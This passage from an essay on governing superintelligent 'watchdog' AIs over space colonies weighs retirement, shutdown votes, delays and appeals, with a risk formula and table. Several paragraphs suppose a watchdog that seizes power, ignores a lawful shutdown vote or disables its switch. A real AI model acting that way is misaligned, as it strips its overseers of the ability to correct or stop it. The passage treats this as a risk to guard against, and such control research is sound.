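People could also agree to retire a watchdog. The colony's inhabitants have the best claim to decide this, since they live under its rule, but people in other colonies would bear much of the risk. A colony of ten million might accept a risk of vacuum decay that 100 million other colonies would never accept. Requiring the other colonies' consent protects them, but it also lets them keep the inhabitants under a watchdog the inhabitants have rejected. Whoever received the retired watchdog's factories and weapons would become the strongest power in the system, so the agreement would have to provide for dismantling them.

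Forethought suggests that the watchdogs could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system, and ideally once the expansion of the universe has separated the galaxies for good, so that a vacuum collapse in one galaxy could not spread to the others. On some plausible cosmological theories, the vast majority of people will live in this late period, so only a small fraction would ever live under surveillance. That fraction would be even smaller if civilisation lay dormant for billions of years first.

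The late switch-off would contain a vacuum collapse only at the boundary of a galaxy, leaving the millions of star systems inside it exposed to one another. Forethought also acknowledges that the plan would not prevent suffering. This gap is serious because the plan's appeal depends on most lives coming after the switch-off. If 99% of them do, then 99% of people escape surveillance but also lose the watchdogs' protection against anyone who wants to torture them.

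The people of each galaxy could instead choose at that point whether to retire their watchdogs or keep them for this one purpose. To do so, each galaxy would need an amendment procedure that still works billions of years after the founders wrote it.

### Whether the inhabitants can be the final check

Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people will keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if whoever controls it allows them to. Today the most powerful person has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, which limits what a would-be dictator can do. Dickens considers whether everyone could have a personal AI to protect their interests, with a gradual process to keep power balanced, but warns that spreading AI widely raises the risk of catastrophe from competition.

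Giving a watchdog a decisive advantage deliberately removes that balance. Hurwicz's self-enforcing arrangements require that the colonists be able to punish the watchdog, and they could not. They might still have a legal right to overrule it, but that right would work only if the watchdog chose to respect it.

The argument for a right to resist is that the founders may be wrong. They may define suffering badly or fail to foresee a kind of tyranny that the watchdog ends up protecting, and the inhabitants will be the first to feel the effects. The objection is that any opening for justified rebels is also open to the rare person who wants to destroy everything, and with 100 million colonies, someone will probably try to use it.

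We can compare these risks for a switch that turns the watchdog off if enough inhabitants vote for it. Let s be the chance per century that the watchdog goes bad, p the chance that the switch then still works, and g the chance that a bad watchdog left running would destroy all N colonies instead of ruling only its own. Let u be the chance per century that the inhabitants turn off a sound watchdog, and v the chance that somebody then destroys all the colonies. If we count a colony lost to tyranny the same as one destroyed, the switch saves more colonies than it costs when

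ps(g + 1/N) > uv.

Suppose that s and u are equal and N is 100 million:

| Chance that a bad watchdog destroys all colonies (g) | Chance that turning off a sound one leads to this (v) | How often the switch must work (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | Not worth having even if it always works |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Not worth having even if it always works |
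| 50% | 10% | 20% |

In the second row, ordinary colonists turn off a sound watchdog by mistake, which usually has little effect. In the third, many of the people behind the vote want to destroy the universe. The argument about resistance therefore depends largely on who would be likely to use the switch wrongly. It also depends on whether physics allows anyone to destroy other colonies. If it doesn't, g and v are both zero, and any switch that might work is worth having.

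p is probably low when the colonists most need it to be high, because a watchdog that had seized power would ignore the vote or disable the switch, while a sound one would obey. The switch would be most useful against a watchdog that was flawed but still respected votes, such as one that applied a bad definition of suffering.

A delay would make the switch less useful to destroyers. Suppose a vote to turn off the watchdog takes effect after 30 years, unless a neighbouring colony objects. A neighbour ten light-years away would hear of the vote in year 10, and its objection would arrive in year 20. Destroyers would have to keep their majority for 30 years and persuade the neighbours not to object. But the victims of a cruel but law-abiding watchdog would also have to endure it for those 30 years, and a frightened neighbour might always object.

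A right of appeal is a more limited way to overrule a watchdog. The watchdog could stop a suspicious machine at once and let its owner appeal afterwards, so that an appeal never gave anyone time to finish a destructive act. For orders against people, such as a ban on a political party, the appeal could come first, since wrongly delaying a ban would rarely endanger another colony. Parrack has suggested something similar for the code itself, with definitions of catastrophe and tyranny only softly locked in so that people could amend them later.

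A vote to shut down the watchdog would have some value even if the watchdog ignored it, because refusing a lawful order would clearly show that it had exceeded its mandate. The inhabitants could not enforce the result, but if they had a protected right to send messages to other stars, the neighbours would know by year 40 that something was wrong. If the messages stopped, the neighbours would have reason to suspect it sooner.
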